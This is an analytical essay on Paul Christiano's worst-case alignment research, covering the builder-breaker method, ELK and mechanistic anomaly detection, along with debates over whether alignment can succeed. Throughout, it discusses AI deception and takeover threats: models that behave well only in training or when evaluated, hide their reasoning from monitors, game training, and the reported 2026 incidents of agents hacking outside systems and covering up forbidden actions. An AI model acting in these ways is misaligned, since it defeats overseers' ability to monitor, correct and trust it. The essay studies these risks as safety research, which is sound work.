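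Another commenter on *My research methodology* raised a borderline case. The commenter had designed an AI with three safety interlocks and wanted to assume a low risk that the AI would mispredict the effects of removing them, which experiments could support. Engineers routinely reduce risks this way, and a developer might sensibly do the same. But the misprediction is still possible, so a breaker can build a failure story on it, and if the builder may dismiss that story as unlikely, the game is no longer about the worst case.

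### Christiano's reasons

Christiano based his optimism on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He wrote that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis, but that the intuitions justified a probability of about 50 per cent.

One reason was his own progress. Ten years earlier, the problem had seemed close to hopeless to him. He then came to think that one could define an AI's goal indirectly, by reference to a process instead of a list of values. Later he decided that people could evaluate an AI's actions instead of their outcomes, and that AI assistants could help them judge actions they wouldn't otherwise understand. Imitative generalization looked like a way around the main remaining limitation of that idea. He acknowledged that much of this progress was rediscovering things other people already knew.

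This is fairly weak evidence. It shows that Christiano understood the problem much better than before, but not how far he still had to go. He had also been too optimistic at least once. He told Rohin Shah in the comments that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. The essay that lists imitative generalization as progress also contains a failure story for it.

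Christiano also had a more general reason, which came from his background in theoretical computer science. He thought that for some kinds of problems, including almost all of those in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either find a solution or come to understand why they can't. He considered practical alignment a messy engineering problem, but the worst-case version seemed to him more like a theory problem. He admitted that it could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. But such cases seemed rare to him, and even with P versus NP, theorists had learned something about why a proof is hard to find.

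The track record of theory problems being resolved is weaker evidence that a solution exists than it seems. An impossibility proof also counts as a resolution, so the record gives a reason to expect an answer, but no particular reason to expect that a solution exists. It also leaves open how long an answer would take. The record may also make alignment look more tractable than it is, because, as Christiano himself noted, academics usually choose problems partly because they look tractable, whereas he chose alignment because it mattered.

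Christiano had not seen any good argument that a worst-case solution is impossible, and he took this as a reason to lean towards thinking one exists. If worst-case alignment were impossible, he thought, there was a good chance that somebody could explain why. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely it is that someone would already have found the explanation. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that the task is possible, and think that if it were impossible, there would have been a 20 per cent chance of a convincing explanation by 2021. The lack of one raises the probability that the task is possible to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 per cent. If that chance were 80 per cent instead, the probability would rise to about 83 per cent. Few people had looked by 2021, so the smaller increase seems closer to the truth, which fits Christiano's description of the evidence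 as a reason to be "a bit more optimistic for now".

One commenter proposed a general obstacle for schemes that use AI assistants to oversee other AIs. Perhaps no model is both capable enough to be a useful overseer and simple enough for people to check unaided. The commenter compared this to evolution, where the first mammal was simple enough and humans might be capable enough, but apparently no creature in between was both. The commenter anticipated the reply that evolution was not selecting for such a creature, and answered that people do not know how to search for one either. This is a useful failure story, but its premise is that no suitable model exists. An impossibility argument would need a reason to believe that premise.

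Christiano also felt strongly that developers should be able to avoid egregious misalignment, at least for a known technique like machine learning, if they understood what they were doing. He didn't feel this way about most unsolved problems. He used the feeling as a guide, asking whether each smaller problem also seemed obviously solvable, and he thought this had not yet led him into a dead end. The intuition is hard for others to assess, and it attracted the most criticism.

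His last reason is more about whether a solution would be compact than whether one exists. Modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working as developers scale them up, so alignment might rely on such algorithms too. Some people regard this as bad news for alignment, with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" in mind that general methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Christiano thought it was great news for anyone looking for a simple solution.

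The comparison makes simple alignment techniques more plausible, and RLHF is already one. But researchers adopted these algorithms because they work well in practice, and nobody required gradient descent to succeed on every network and dataset a critic could imagine. Their success is therefore only slight evidence that a simple alignment method would meet the worst-case standard.

In the AXRP interview, Christiano doubted that AI would suddenly become far more capable, partly because a small overlooked idea rarely makes a huge difference in a field where many people are working. Even an insight worth a tenfold increase in computing power would be exceptional. But he tied the rarity of such insights to how mature and crowded a field is, and very few people were doing worst-case alignment theory. His reasoning is therefore compatible with hoping that two people at a whiteboard would find the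 key to alignment, as long as they find it before the field becomes crowded.

### What the 25 to 50 per cent covers

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance that "we can find an alignment strategy that looks like it works", meaning that nobody could come up with a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. His rules also reject uncompetitive schemes, so the strategy presumably has to be competitive too. Because he was looking for the strategy on paper, the estimate in practice covers only compact ones. It has no deadline, and it doesn't cover whether the strategy would really work or whether anyone would use it.

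He also mentions a "50% probability of possibility", meaning the chance that the task can be done at all. Together, the two estimates imply a good deal of confidence that researchers would find a solution if one exists. If a solution has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and researchers never mistake a bad scheme for a good one, then a 25 per cent chance of success means they would find an existing solution half the time, and a 50 per cent chance means they would always find it. A 10 per cent chance of being fooled when no solution exists would lower these figures to 40 and 90 per cent. Christiano probably did not intend anyone to combine his rough estimates like this, but they suggest that in 2021 he worried more about whether a solution existed than about whether people could find it. He wrote that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the method.

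On AXRP, Christiano gave a "50-50" chance that there could be a nice algorithm that lets developers do something like deep learning without it killing everyone. That sounds like an estimate for a scheme that works, whereas the essay's estimate is for one that appears to work. When a commenter on the essay raised this difference, Christiano replied that it wouldn't matter until researchers had a scheme they couldn't break, which felt a long way off. He suspected that by then they would at least have "the right basic shape of an algorithm".

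Christiano knew that many people thought even this too optimistic. Some researchers at AI companies expected existing techniques to be roughly good enough, while those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, were very pessimistic about aligning anything like deep learning. According to him, people in both groups expected him to make no progress for years and then give up.

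### Is misalignment the default?

The essay originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable however the facts turned out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in the comments that this was a "bizarre way to describe" the default result of optimising for almost anything. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could make more of them by deceiving people who might stop it. Yudkowsky worried that newcomers would think misalignment happens only if someone adds unusual code to a model. In fact, nobody could yet write even a skeleton of the code that would prevent it.

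Christiano changed the wording and defended the intuition. He compared misalignment to a malicious compressed file that, when opened, makes the computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. Software written without extensive precautions may well behave like this, so in that sense it is the default. But programmers should still be able to rule it out by writing the software correctly, whatever the logical facts about compression. He also rejected Yudkowsky's inference about real AI development. Even if optimising for "almost anything" leads to egregious misalignment, developers' attempts to build something useful might not.

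Another commenter made a similar argument about bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down, but someone who bet on newly finished bridges staying up would usually win, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Yudkowsky answered that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over, and that nobody could do this in alignment. Someone else suggested that bridges probably did collapse quite often before engineers had exact models.

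I think Yudkowsky is right about the limits of these comparisons. We know that secure software and stable bridges are possible largely because people have built them. Without a working example, we have only a feeling that misalignment is avoidable. But his reply doesn't show that a solution is impossible, since we would lack a sketch whether none exists or nobody has found one yet.

Christiano did not expect anyone to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case, and saw no reason why that should be possible. An AI that searches for ingenious ways to kill its developers seemed different to him, because he thought such a search could only come from an avoidable design mistake. A commenter objected that "avoidable" means very little, since sitting on a live grenade is avoidable too. The commenter did see one difference from bridges. Every bridge has some load that would break it, whereas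 there may be a way to build an AI that never turns on its developers.

There might be no such way if MIRI's deeper objection is right. Christiano hopes to separate what an AI knows from what it wants, so that developers can keep the knowledge and discard the bad intentions. As he explained on AXRP, MIRI's researchers suspect that ability and intention can't be separated, because the core of being a capable agent is bound up with pursuing goals, and it makes little sense to talk of extracting the intelligence without them. If so, the worst-case problem may have no solution for anything like deep learning. Christiano said he mostly worked on other ways in which the separation could be hard, such as AIs with unfamiliar concepts. A scheme could therefore handle all of those cases without addressing MIRI's main reason for expecting failure.

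Yudkowsky's pessimism does not depend on the worst-case standard. *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons to expect catastrophe, states that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he isn't talking about perfect or "provable" alignment. Christiano is more optimistic, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that his greater hopes for new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25 to 50 per cent. More of their disagreement came from his view that improvised measures might work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely, which would make a worst-case solution less necessary.

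### An imprecise problem

Christiano said that one big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theory problems is that it is stated extremely imprecisely. There is no definition of which failure stories are plausible, or of which facts about the world a scheme may rely on. But he replied that theory problems do not seem to need full precision to be solvable, and that he felt there was some precise problem he was trying to find.

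Christiano's main example was cryptography. In the early days of modern cryptography, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security, which means roughly that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents. Theorists studying interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering questions, similarly used intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. Christiano admitted that most of theoretical computer science passes through this stage quickly. But since so few people had tried his approach to alignment, he did not think it had clearly stayed in this stage longer than usual.

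These examples show that an informal game can lead to a precise theory, but they all come from fields where it did. Imprecision also weakens his argument from the lack of an impossibility proof. Proving that no scheme can work requires a definition of what counts as working, so until there is one, we should not expect a proof even if the task is impossible.

The researcher Wei Dai asked why cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Cryptographers write formal security proofs, but systems with such proofs have turned out to be vulnerable. Dai also asked whether Christiano would demand similar proofs before letting an AI become superintelligent, and what he would do if they were infeasible or if he couldn't be confident in their definitions and assumptions.

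Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where careful analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the systems remain vulnerable mostly because people don't make security a priority. He thought even he, a layperson with a background in theory, could describe attacks that a typical system's security proof doesn't rule out. He also questioned the comparison with cryptography, because a cryptographer has to defend against an adversary who already exists, while alignment is more about not creating one.

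Christiano suggested SSH, a widely used system for logging in to remote computers, as a test. A published security proof for SSH might have no important weakness, one that people already knew about, one that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort, or one that only an expert could find with a lot of effort. He guessed that people already knew of a weakness or, failing that, that a layperson could find one.

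His guess affects how far we should trust the builder-breaker method. If the weaknesses in security proofs are usually obvious, a determined breaker should catch the same kind of flaw in an alignment scheme. If finding them often takes an expert a lot of effort, a scheme could survive years of attack and still be unsafe. *AI safety mindset* quotes someone who invented a cipher as a college student in the early 1970s. It seemed uncrackable even by the best-equipped intelligence agencies, but years later the inventor found it in several introductory cryptography texts. The cipher added a simple stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message, and codebreakers can often break such ciphers easily.

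Christiano wanted more assurance than the lack of a failure story. He told Dai that before using a scheme where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties people could prove, tests on inputs chosen to make the AI misbehave, and training runs made as unfavourable as possible without violating the scheme's assumptions. These checks would make him less likely to mistake a bad scheme for a good one. Dai's objection therefore counts mainly against trusting a scheme because nobody has broken it, and much less against the claim that a safe scheme exists.

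## Could alignment succeed without a worst-case solution?

A worst-case solution has to work however neural networks turn out, but developers only have to align the networks they build. If those networks don't become human simulators, for example, a scheme that would fail on a human simulator may be good enough. Alignment could then come from many specific fixes. Developers might notice that a model lies about its test results, change its training until the lying stops, and move on to the next problem. No single fix would be general, and nobody could show that the fixes covered every problem. If alignment works like this, a good outcome would not become much less likely if Christiano failed to find a worst-case solution, or even proved that none exists.

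### Fixing problems as they appear

Most alignment researchers already work more or less this way. Christiano, who had left to run AI safety at a US government institute, returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three families:

- To shape generalisation, researchers study how misalignment arises during training, then adjust the training to make a good result more likely.
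- To prevent malicious behaviour, they build monitors and controls that would make an AI's attempt to take over fail, or change training so that it doesn't encourage such attempts.
- To detect misalignment, they test models for dangerous behaviour or use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of work is helping. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification for their behaviour, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Developers can also hold back a model that still has serious problems. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after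 tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways.

AI can do some of the repair work. At Anthropic, AI agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. With many agents each working on a different problem, a long tail of fixes might therefore grow much faster than one would expect. But benchmarks can measure these failures, and Anthropic contrasts them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

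Two interpretability teams have also moved from more ambitious aims towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now tries to solve problems that directly obstruct advanced AI going well, choosing those that suit its skills and measuring its progress by experiment.

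A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team there had long hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

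This is a strong argument for practical work. Companies have these models now, and a tool that helps explain a recent incident is worth having even if a breaker could easily defeat it. Real incidents also show which failures actually happen, which hypothetical stories can't do. But the two teams were deciding where their work would be useful soonest, so their decisions are only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible or that nobody will need it. Christiano still wants full understanding, but he wrote that he could see why people were trying something more pragmatic, because the ambitious version is extremely hard.

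### Where trial and error stops working

How much a long tail of fixes can achieve depends on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic borrows a graph from his colleague Chris Olah that shows three ways to distribute probability over a scale of difficulty. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. The steam engine fits the long-tail view well, since engineers improved it by trial and error long before they had a good theory of heat. A worst-case solution would matter more if alignment were nearer the hard end.

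Hubinger thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. (Christiano's verdict nine months later was harsher. He wrote that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and that developers will probably train increasingly powerful ones that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, or to seem to.)

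Hubinger was still very worried about the future, partly because problems in smarter AIs may be harder to find and fix. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he explains that developers can find and fix a problem when a person can read the record of what an AI did and tell whether it was harmful. But an AI smarter than its overseers may do things they cannot understand, with problems too subtle for them to notice. Success with today's models is therefore weak evidence about later ones, because people can still check what today's models do.

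A supporter of the long tail can reply that people can oversee a much smarter AI in steps, using a model they trust to help oversee a slightly more capable one, then using that model to help oversee the next. This resembles a proof by induction, with today's reasonably well-behaved models as the starting point. But every step has to work, including those where people can no longer tell whether the overseer is right. ARC broke a similar proposal in the ELK contest by imagining a predictor that starts using a completely new way of predicting. A supporter could fairly ask whether real training ever produces such a predictor.

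### Turner's objection and Demski's answer

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, thinks people who play the builder-breaker game too rarely ask that kind of question. He objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that speculative dangers drive researchers towards a tiny, contorted set of solutions. One example he gave was the hope for worst-case robustness.

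Turner's example is an AI that is meant to value diamonds. Developers first train a network to predict and imitate data, then reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the network might come to value the reward itself and try to manipulate whatever produces it. Turner guessed that after the first stage the network would have a concept of a diamond but would not be modelling its own training in detail. The first rewards would then strengthen the parts of the network that aim at diamonds. Once those parts were producing rewarded behaviour, training would do little to strengthen any part that aimed at the reward itself.

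Turner admitted that this argument might fail, but he thought researchers could start testing it immediately. They could look inside a network for the concepts that drive its decisions, then watch how reinforcement learning builds on them.

Demski answered that the game is a way of searching through possible plans. A counterexample makes one region look less promising, and researchers can return to it if the other regions turn out worse. He suggested that forgetting to go back is a mistake by the players, not a flaw in the rules. Turner largely accepted this, and said he was criticising the game as he remembered people practising it.

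Demski thinks the main benefit of the search is that it exposes hidden assumptions. He wants the builder to argue for safety from as few assumptions as possible, state them clearly and reach a meaningful guarantee. A breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or describe a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly, which means that the builder's argument has a gap. In the diamond example, the builder has assumed something about which parts of the network the first rewards will strengthen, and people can test that assumption once the breaker has exposed it.

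Demski uses coins to illustrate how the builder can argue from probability. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several coins comes up heads. Ten coins all come up tails about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the possibility that they all come up tails.

They still disagreed about how much today's experiments can show. Demski compared the problem to judging the land beyond a hill by examining only the near side. A large enough network might already contain, by chance, a small part that models the training process, alongside a part that aims at diamonds. Training would then have to favour the part that aims at diamonds. Turner expected it to, because parts that don't model the training process should be simpler. Demski said that if researchers had a measure of simplicity that reliably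 filtered out models of the training process, he would consider his worry about hidden deception basically resolved. As far as he knew, several people had tried to make such an argument and none had succeeded.

Turner also thought the worry was too general, since a breaker could raise it against any training objective, even a perfect one. Demski guessed that developers would need objectives based on a network's internals as well as its outputs, which is roughly what ARC now hopes to build.

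Turner's objection is a good reason not to rely on the builder-breaker method alone, especially its worst-case form. But someone still has to show that the simple solutions the method discards would work on much more capable AI, and a few encouraging experiments on small networks would not be enough to show this.

### Do the failure stories describe realistic AI?

Critics can also object that the AI a breaker imagines, such as the simple Bayes net in the ELK stories, often looks nothing like a real one. Christiano and colleagues answered in 2021 that a scheme should at least work on an AI that simple.

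Christiano's record as a forecaster provides another answer. In a 2016 essay, he wrote that a large neural network combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention might reach human level. He thought a variant of reinforcement learning might be enough to train it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not yet been invented. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the essay still reads like a good description of 2026. He expects even smaller changes between current AI and broadly superhuman AI.

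Christiano therefore doubts that researchers gain much by waiting to see how their methods fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He thinks a model that tries this to get reward would only have to be smarter to try to take over the US government, and that nothing conceptually surprising would have to change.

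The forecast is good evidence that researchers can describe the general form of future AI on paper, and so can start on some of its problems early. It is weaker evidence for the stories about ELK, which depend on the concepts a network uses internally. Someone could predict the importance of attention and reinforcement learning and still be wrong about whether networks learn to simulate human judges. Christiano also concedes to his critics that he undervalued scientific understanding in 2016. He thinks it should now be the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort going to fundamentally new methods.

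### How all the fixes could fail at once

In a long tail of fixes, no single fix has to be perfect, but the protection they give together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, and each has a 25 per cent chance of failing against a dangerous AI. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is less than one in a million. If they share a weakness, that chance could be as high as 25 per cent, the same as for a single safeguard.

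Demski suggests measuring the safety margin by counting how many assumptions could turn out false while still leaving at least one good argument for safety. With three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair of them, the margin is one, because if any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. A hundred safeguards that all assume people can recognise bad behaviour have a margin of zero, because they all fail if that assumption is false.

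Christiano worries that current methods depend on a few shared assumptions of this kind. Adjusting the details of training helps only if those details affect what sort of model comes out. However developers set up training, very capable models may all end up gaming it, which means they try to do whatever training will reinforce. If developers penalise bad behaviour, such a model may try harder to avoid the penalty. The human simulator poses a similar problem, since it also does well whenever people can check its answers.

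Monitors and controls depend on people recognising malicious behaviour, at least when somebody points it out. Beyond some level of AI ability, people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or raised a false alarm. Better tests might reveal the danger without giving developers a way to remove it. Developers could stop building more powerful AI for a while, but Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

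The most worrying AI might also look the safest. Current systems can often tell when people are evaluating them. An AI with an ambitious long-term goal might want people to deploy it as widely as possible, and would then behave well in every evaluation. Further training might make it more intelligent without changing the goal. Developers could therefore fix every problem they can see and still miss the most important one, which is the goal itself.

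Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that developers can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. His estimate of the overall chance of an AI takeover is similar, but he calls this a bit of a coincidence. An AI could take over even if the methods are adequate, because developers might apply them badly. If the methods do break down, people might still prevent a takeover by finding a new approach or agreeing not to build AI they can't control.

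In a November 2026 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This can be consistent with the August estimate, though it may seem more pessimistic. Suppose that shaping generalisation and preventing malicious behaviour each have a 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that both fail is 25 per cent if their failures are independent and 50 per cent if they always fail together. His figures are therefore compatible with methods within a family failing together, but suggest that he does not expect one cause to defeat every method. The comparison is rough, since controlling superintelligence may be harder than controlling the first broadly superhuman AI.

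A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought the August estimate was far too optimistic. The commenter argued that none of the alignment techniques companies use has a real chance of scaling further. They said that most of the work consists of building training tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that models behave much as they would if developers had trained them only to be useful. As evidence, the commenter said that recent cybersecurity incidents seemed to happen at roughly similar rates across all models, even though companies had invested very different amounts in alignment, and that companies had failed to notice for weeks that their models were hacking outsiders.

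Christiano replied that he counts such training tasks as existing techniques, along with training a model on documents about its intended behaviour and having another AI monitor its activity. He thinks companies could put much more effort into all of these. The commenter then conceded that success this way was "not impossible", but said the case for it was very weak. If the commenter is right about the incidents, alignment work has added little safety so far. That could be because the techniques can't work, or because companies have barely tried.

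### Worst-case work as a backup

Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup if more ordinary methods fail. ARC hopes to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new situations, and to use those predictions in training. Christiano wants methods that would probably work even if every competitive training run produced a model that games its training. Such methods would keep the main attraction of a worst-case solution, which is that developers would not have to hope that training happens to go well.

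He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers this exceptionally good for a project of its size. He also thinks that if ARC's technical bet is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

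Developers could instead wait until existing methods fail and then look for a replacement. But Christiano expects that even a very successful effort to buy time would probably gain only months or years, much of which would go to dealing with immediate threats. AI might help, and Patel, summarising the interview, describes the hope that AIs will work out a solution during very rapid AI progress. In August, Christiano worried that AIs' strategic advice and conceptual research might still be "slop" that looks good only in the short term. He thought AI would be especially hard to use on ambitious projects that nobody had already organised into clear tasks. This makes early theoretical work more valuable, even if AIs eventually finish it.

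There may not be much time for either approach. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in several months to several years. The shorter the time, the fewer rounds of trial and error developers get, and the less likely ARC is to finish. A project with a 10 per cent chance of success makes sense as a backup for some researchers, but it would be a poor reason to take most people away from improving the methods companies use now.

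### If no worst-case solution exists

In the 70 to 80 per cent of cases where existing methods can scale, the lack of a worst-case solution would matter little. The breaker's stories would still describe possible AIs, but developers could avoid building those AIs. Developers would mainly need to apply the available methods carefully enough, and they could still fail to do so.

In the other 20 to 30 per cent of cases, people would have lost one of their best hopes for replacing existing methods. In 2021, Christiano estimated that there was about an even chance that a worst-case solution was possible. If existing methods have a 25 per cent chance of breaking down, there is roughly a one in eight chance that they break down and no worst-case solution exists. This calculation treats the two chances as independent, which is reasonable as a first guess because a worst-case solution has to work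 however networks turn out, so whether one exists should not depend on how they actually do.

Even without a worst-case solution, some other scheme might work on the networks people really build, by relying on a property that not every possible network has. For instance, if every remaining failure story required a predictor whose concepts nobody could translate, developers would want to know whether their own predictors were like that. If they were, or if nobody could tell, the remaining option would be not to build the AI, for as long as governments and companies could stick to that decision.

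## Why did the search turn to explaining neural networks?

The most promising idea in the 2021 report on ELK was to tell honest and dishonest reporters apart by tracing the reasons behind their answers. Over the next year, Christiano and Mark Xu shifted almost all their effort to it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano posted in November 2022, describes a way to use the idea without first training an honest reporter.

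### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

Developers start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The AI's predictions for these situations share a specific pattern: millions of pixels form an image of a diamond that is consistent across camera angles and from frame to frame. The developers look for an explanation of how the network's weights produce this pattern. When the AI later predicts another picture of a safe diamond, they check whether the same explanation still applies. If it doesn't, something other than a safe diamond may be producing the picture.

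ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it checks whether the network processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks normal.

Suppose the video of a diamond normally stays the same because the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but now that's because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would break the normal explanation. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

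Many ELK schemes failed because they needed a way to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. This approach avoids that problem because no human has to read the explanation, which can be enormous and strange as long as a computer can check whether it applies.

The same check might catch an AI that behaves well only during training. ARC imagines an AI that wants paperclips. It predicts videos accurately in training to survive, then gives false answers later to help a robot rebellion. During training, its answers depend on what it believes about the videos, but later they depend on its strategy.

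A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, and the training data might include a little undetected tampering, so ARC proposed a cautious rule. Developers choose a small number ε, larger than the share of reassuring pictures that could be due to tampering. They then consider every part of the explanation that by itself accounts for at least 1 − ε of those pictures. If any such part fails to account for a new picture, they treat the picture as suspect.

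Suppose that among the training cases where the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90 per cent, the locks held in 9.8 per cent, a guard dog scared off the thief in 0.1 per cent, and someone tampered with the camera in 0.1 per cent. With ε at 0.15 per cent, the developers can leave out tampering and still account for enough of the pictures, so the rule flags any new case of tampering. They could leave out the dog instead, so the rule also flags any new case where the dog scares off a thief. A new case where the locks hold will pass, because leaving out the locks would leave too many pictures unexplained.

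Christiano considered false alarms like this manageable. A more severe problem arises when the AI does something good for an unusual reason. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the AI's first clever defence may look as abnormal as tampering. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On an uneventful day or after a successful defence, both sensors read normally for the same reason, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both, they still read normally, but not because the diamond is safe. ARC mostly put this remedy aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

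### Three steps and a forecast

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the same period, divides the plan into three steps:

1. Formalise heuristic explanations, so that "explanation" has a precise meaning.
2. Find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to separate the real thing from a faked picture of it.
3. Check whether a particular case of the behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

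A heuristic explanation is a formal argument, weaker than a proof, that uses a computation's structure to predict its behaviour approximately. Mathematicians already reason informally in this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If a number's being prime did not affect the chance that the number two higher is prime, about one number in 430 would begin a twin pair. But a prime this large is odd, so the number two higher is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Allowing for this, and for similar facts about division by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about one in 325. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can be revised by further true observations. ARC wanted rules precise enough for a computer to reason like this about a neural network.

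ARC had some intuition about why the first and third steps should be possible, and expected "significant progress" on them over the next six months. It considered the second step, finding the explanations, the main technical risk because it had no simple story about why this should be possible.

Researchers hoped that finding an explanation would be feasible because it might need no more parameters than the network itself. If so, developers could search for both at once, and each small change to the network would need only a small change to the explanation. An explanation of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could then be feasible to find even if it were far too large for anyone to read.

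ARC already knew a counterexample to the simplest version of this hope. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in how the cells behave might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation longer than the rules. ARC replied that such a pattern has a large effect only if it often arises by chance while the model runs, so a search that generated random cells for about as long would also find it.

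ARC also thought that alignment might have a deeper problem if finding explanations proved impossible. Even if people could label every training case perfectly, however complicated, developers would still need to find some computation that separates real safety from tampering. If they couldn't find one, no reporter could learn to tell the two apart, and it would hardly make sense to say that the AI "knew" the difference. ARC had neither a strong argument that such a computation can always be found nor a convincing counterexample.

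A sceptic might say that ARC hides the hard part of alignment in "finding explanations" and then solves everything else. ARC's best answer was that a formal definition of explanation would at least turn the hard part into a well-posed search problem, because a computer could score each candidate explanation. That would be real progress on a problem that people can barely state, but only if ARC found such a definition.

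By June 2026, about three and a half years later, it had not. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher writes that ARC had no good way to encode the structure that makes a network behave unexpectedly, and did not fully understand even one non-trivial example. Anomaly detection was in a worse state, since nobody had stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The researcher could not begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many colleagues were still optimistic.

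The forecast was therefore wrong about the third step, and at best partly right about the first. Some of the delay was deliberate, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave anomaly detection lower priority while it worked on why networks perform well in training. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC adopted a more concrete goal in 2025, which was to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Developers could use such predictions to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train it to lower the estimate, without any anomaly detector. The missed deadline shows that ARC misjudged which parts would be easy, though the third step may still be possible.

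Experiments haven't filled the gap either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many kinds of detector on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. These detectors did not use the heuristic explanations ARC has in mind, so their failures are only weak evidence against its plan.

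### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

ARC's search makes sense only if there are explanations to find. ARC's main reason for thinking there are is the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. Under this principle, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, there ought to be an explanation that would make this unsurprising, though it need not be a proof. A trained neural network is also a mathematical object, and it performs far better than a network with random weights, so by the same principle there should be a reason why.

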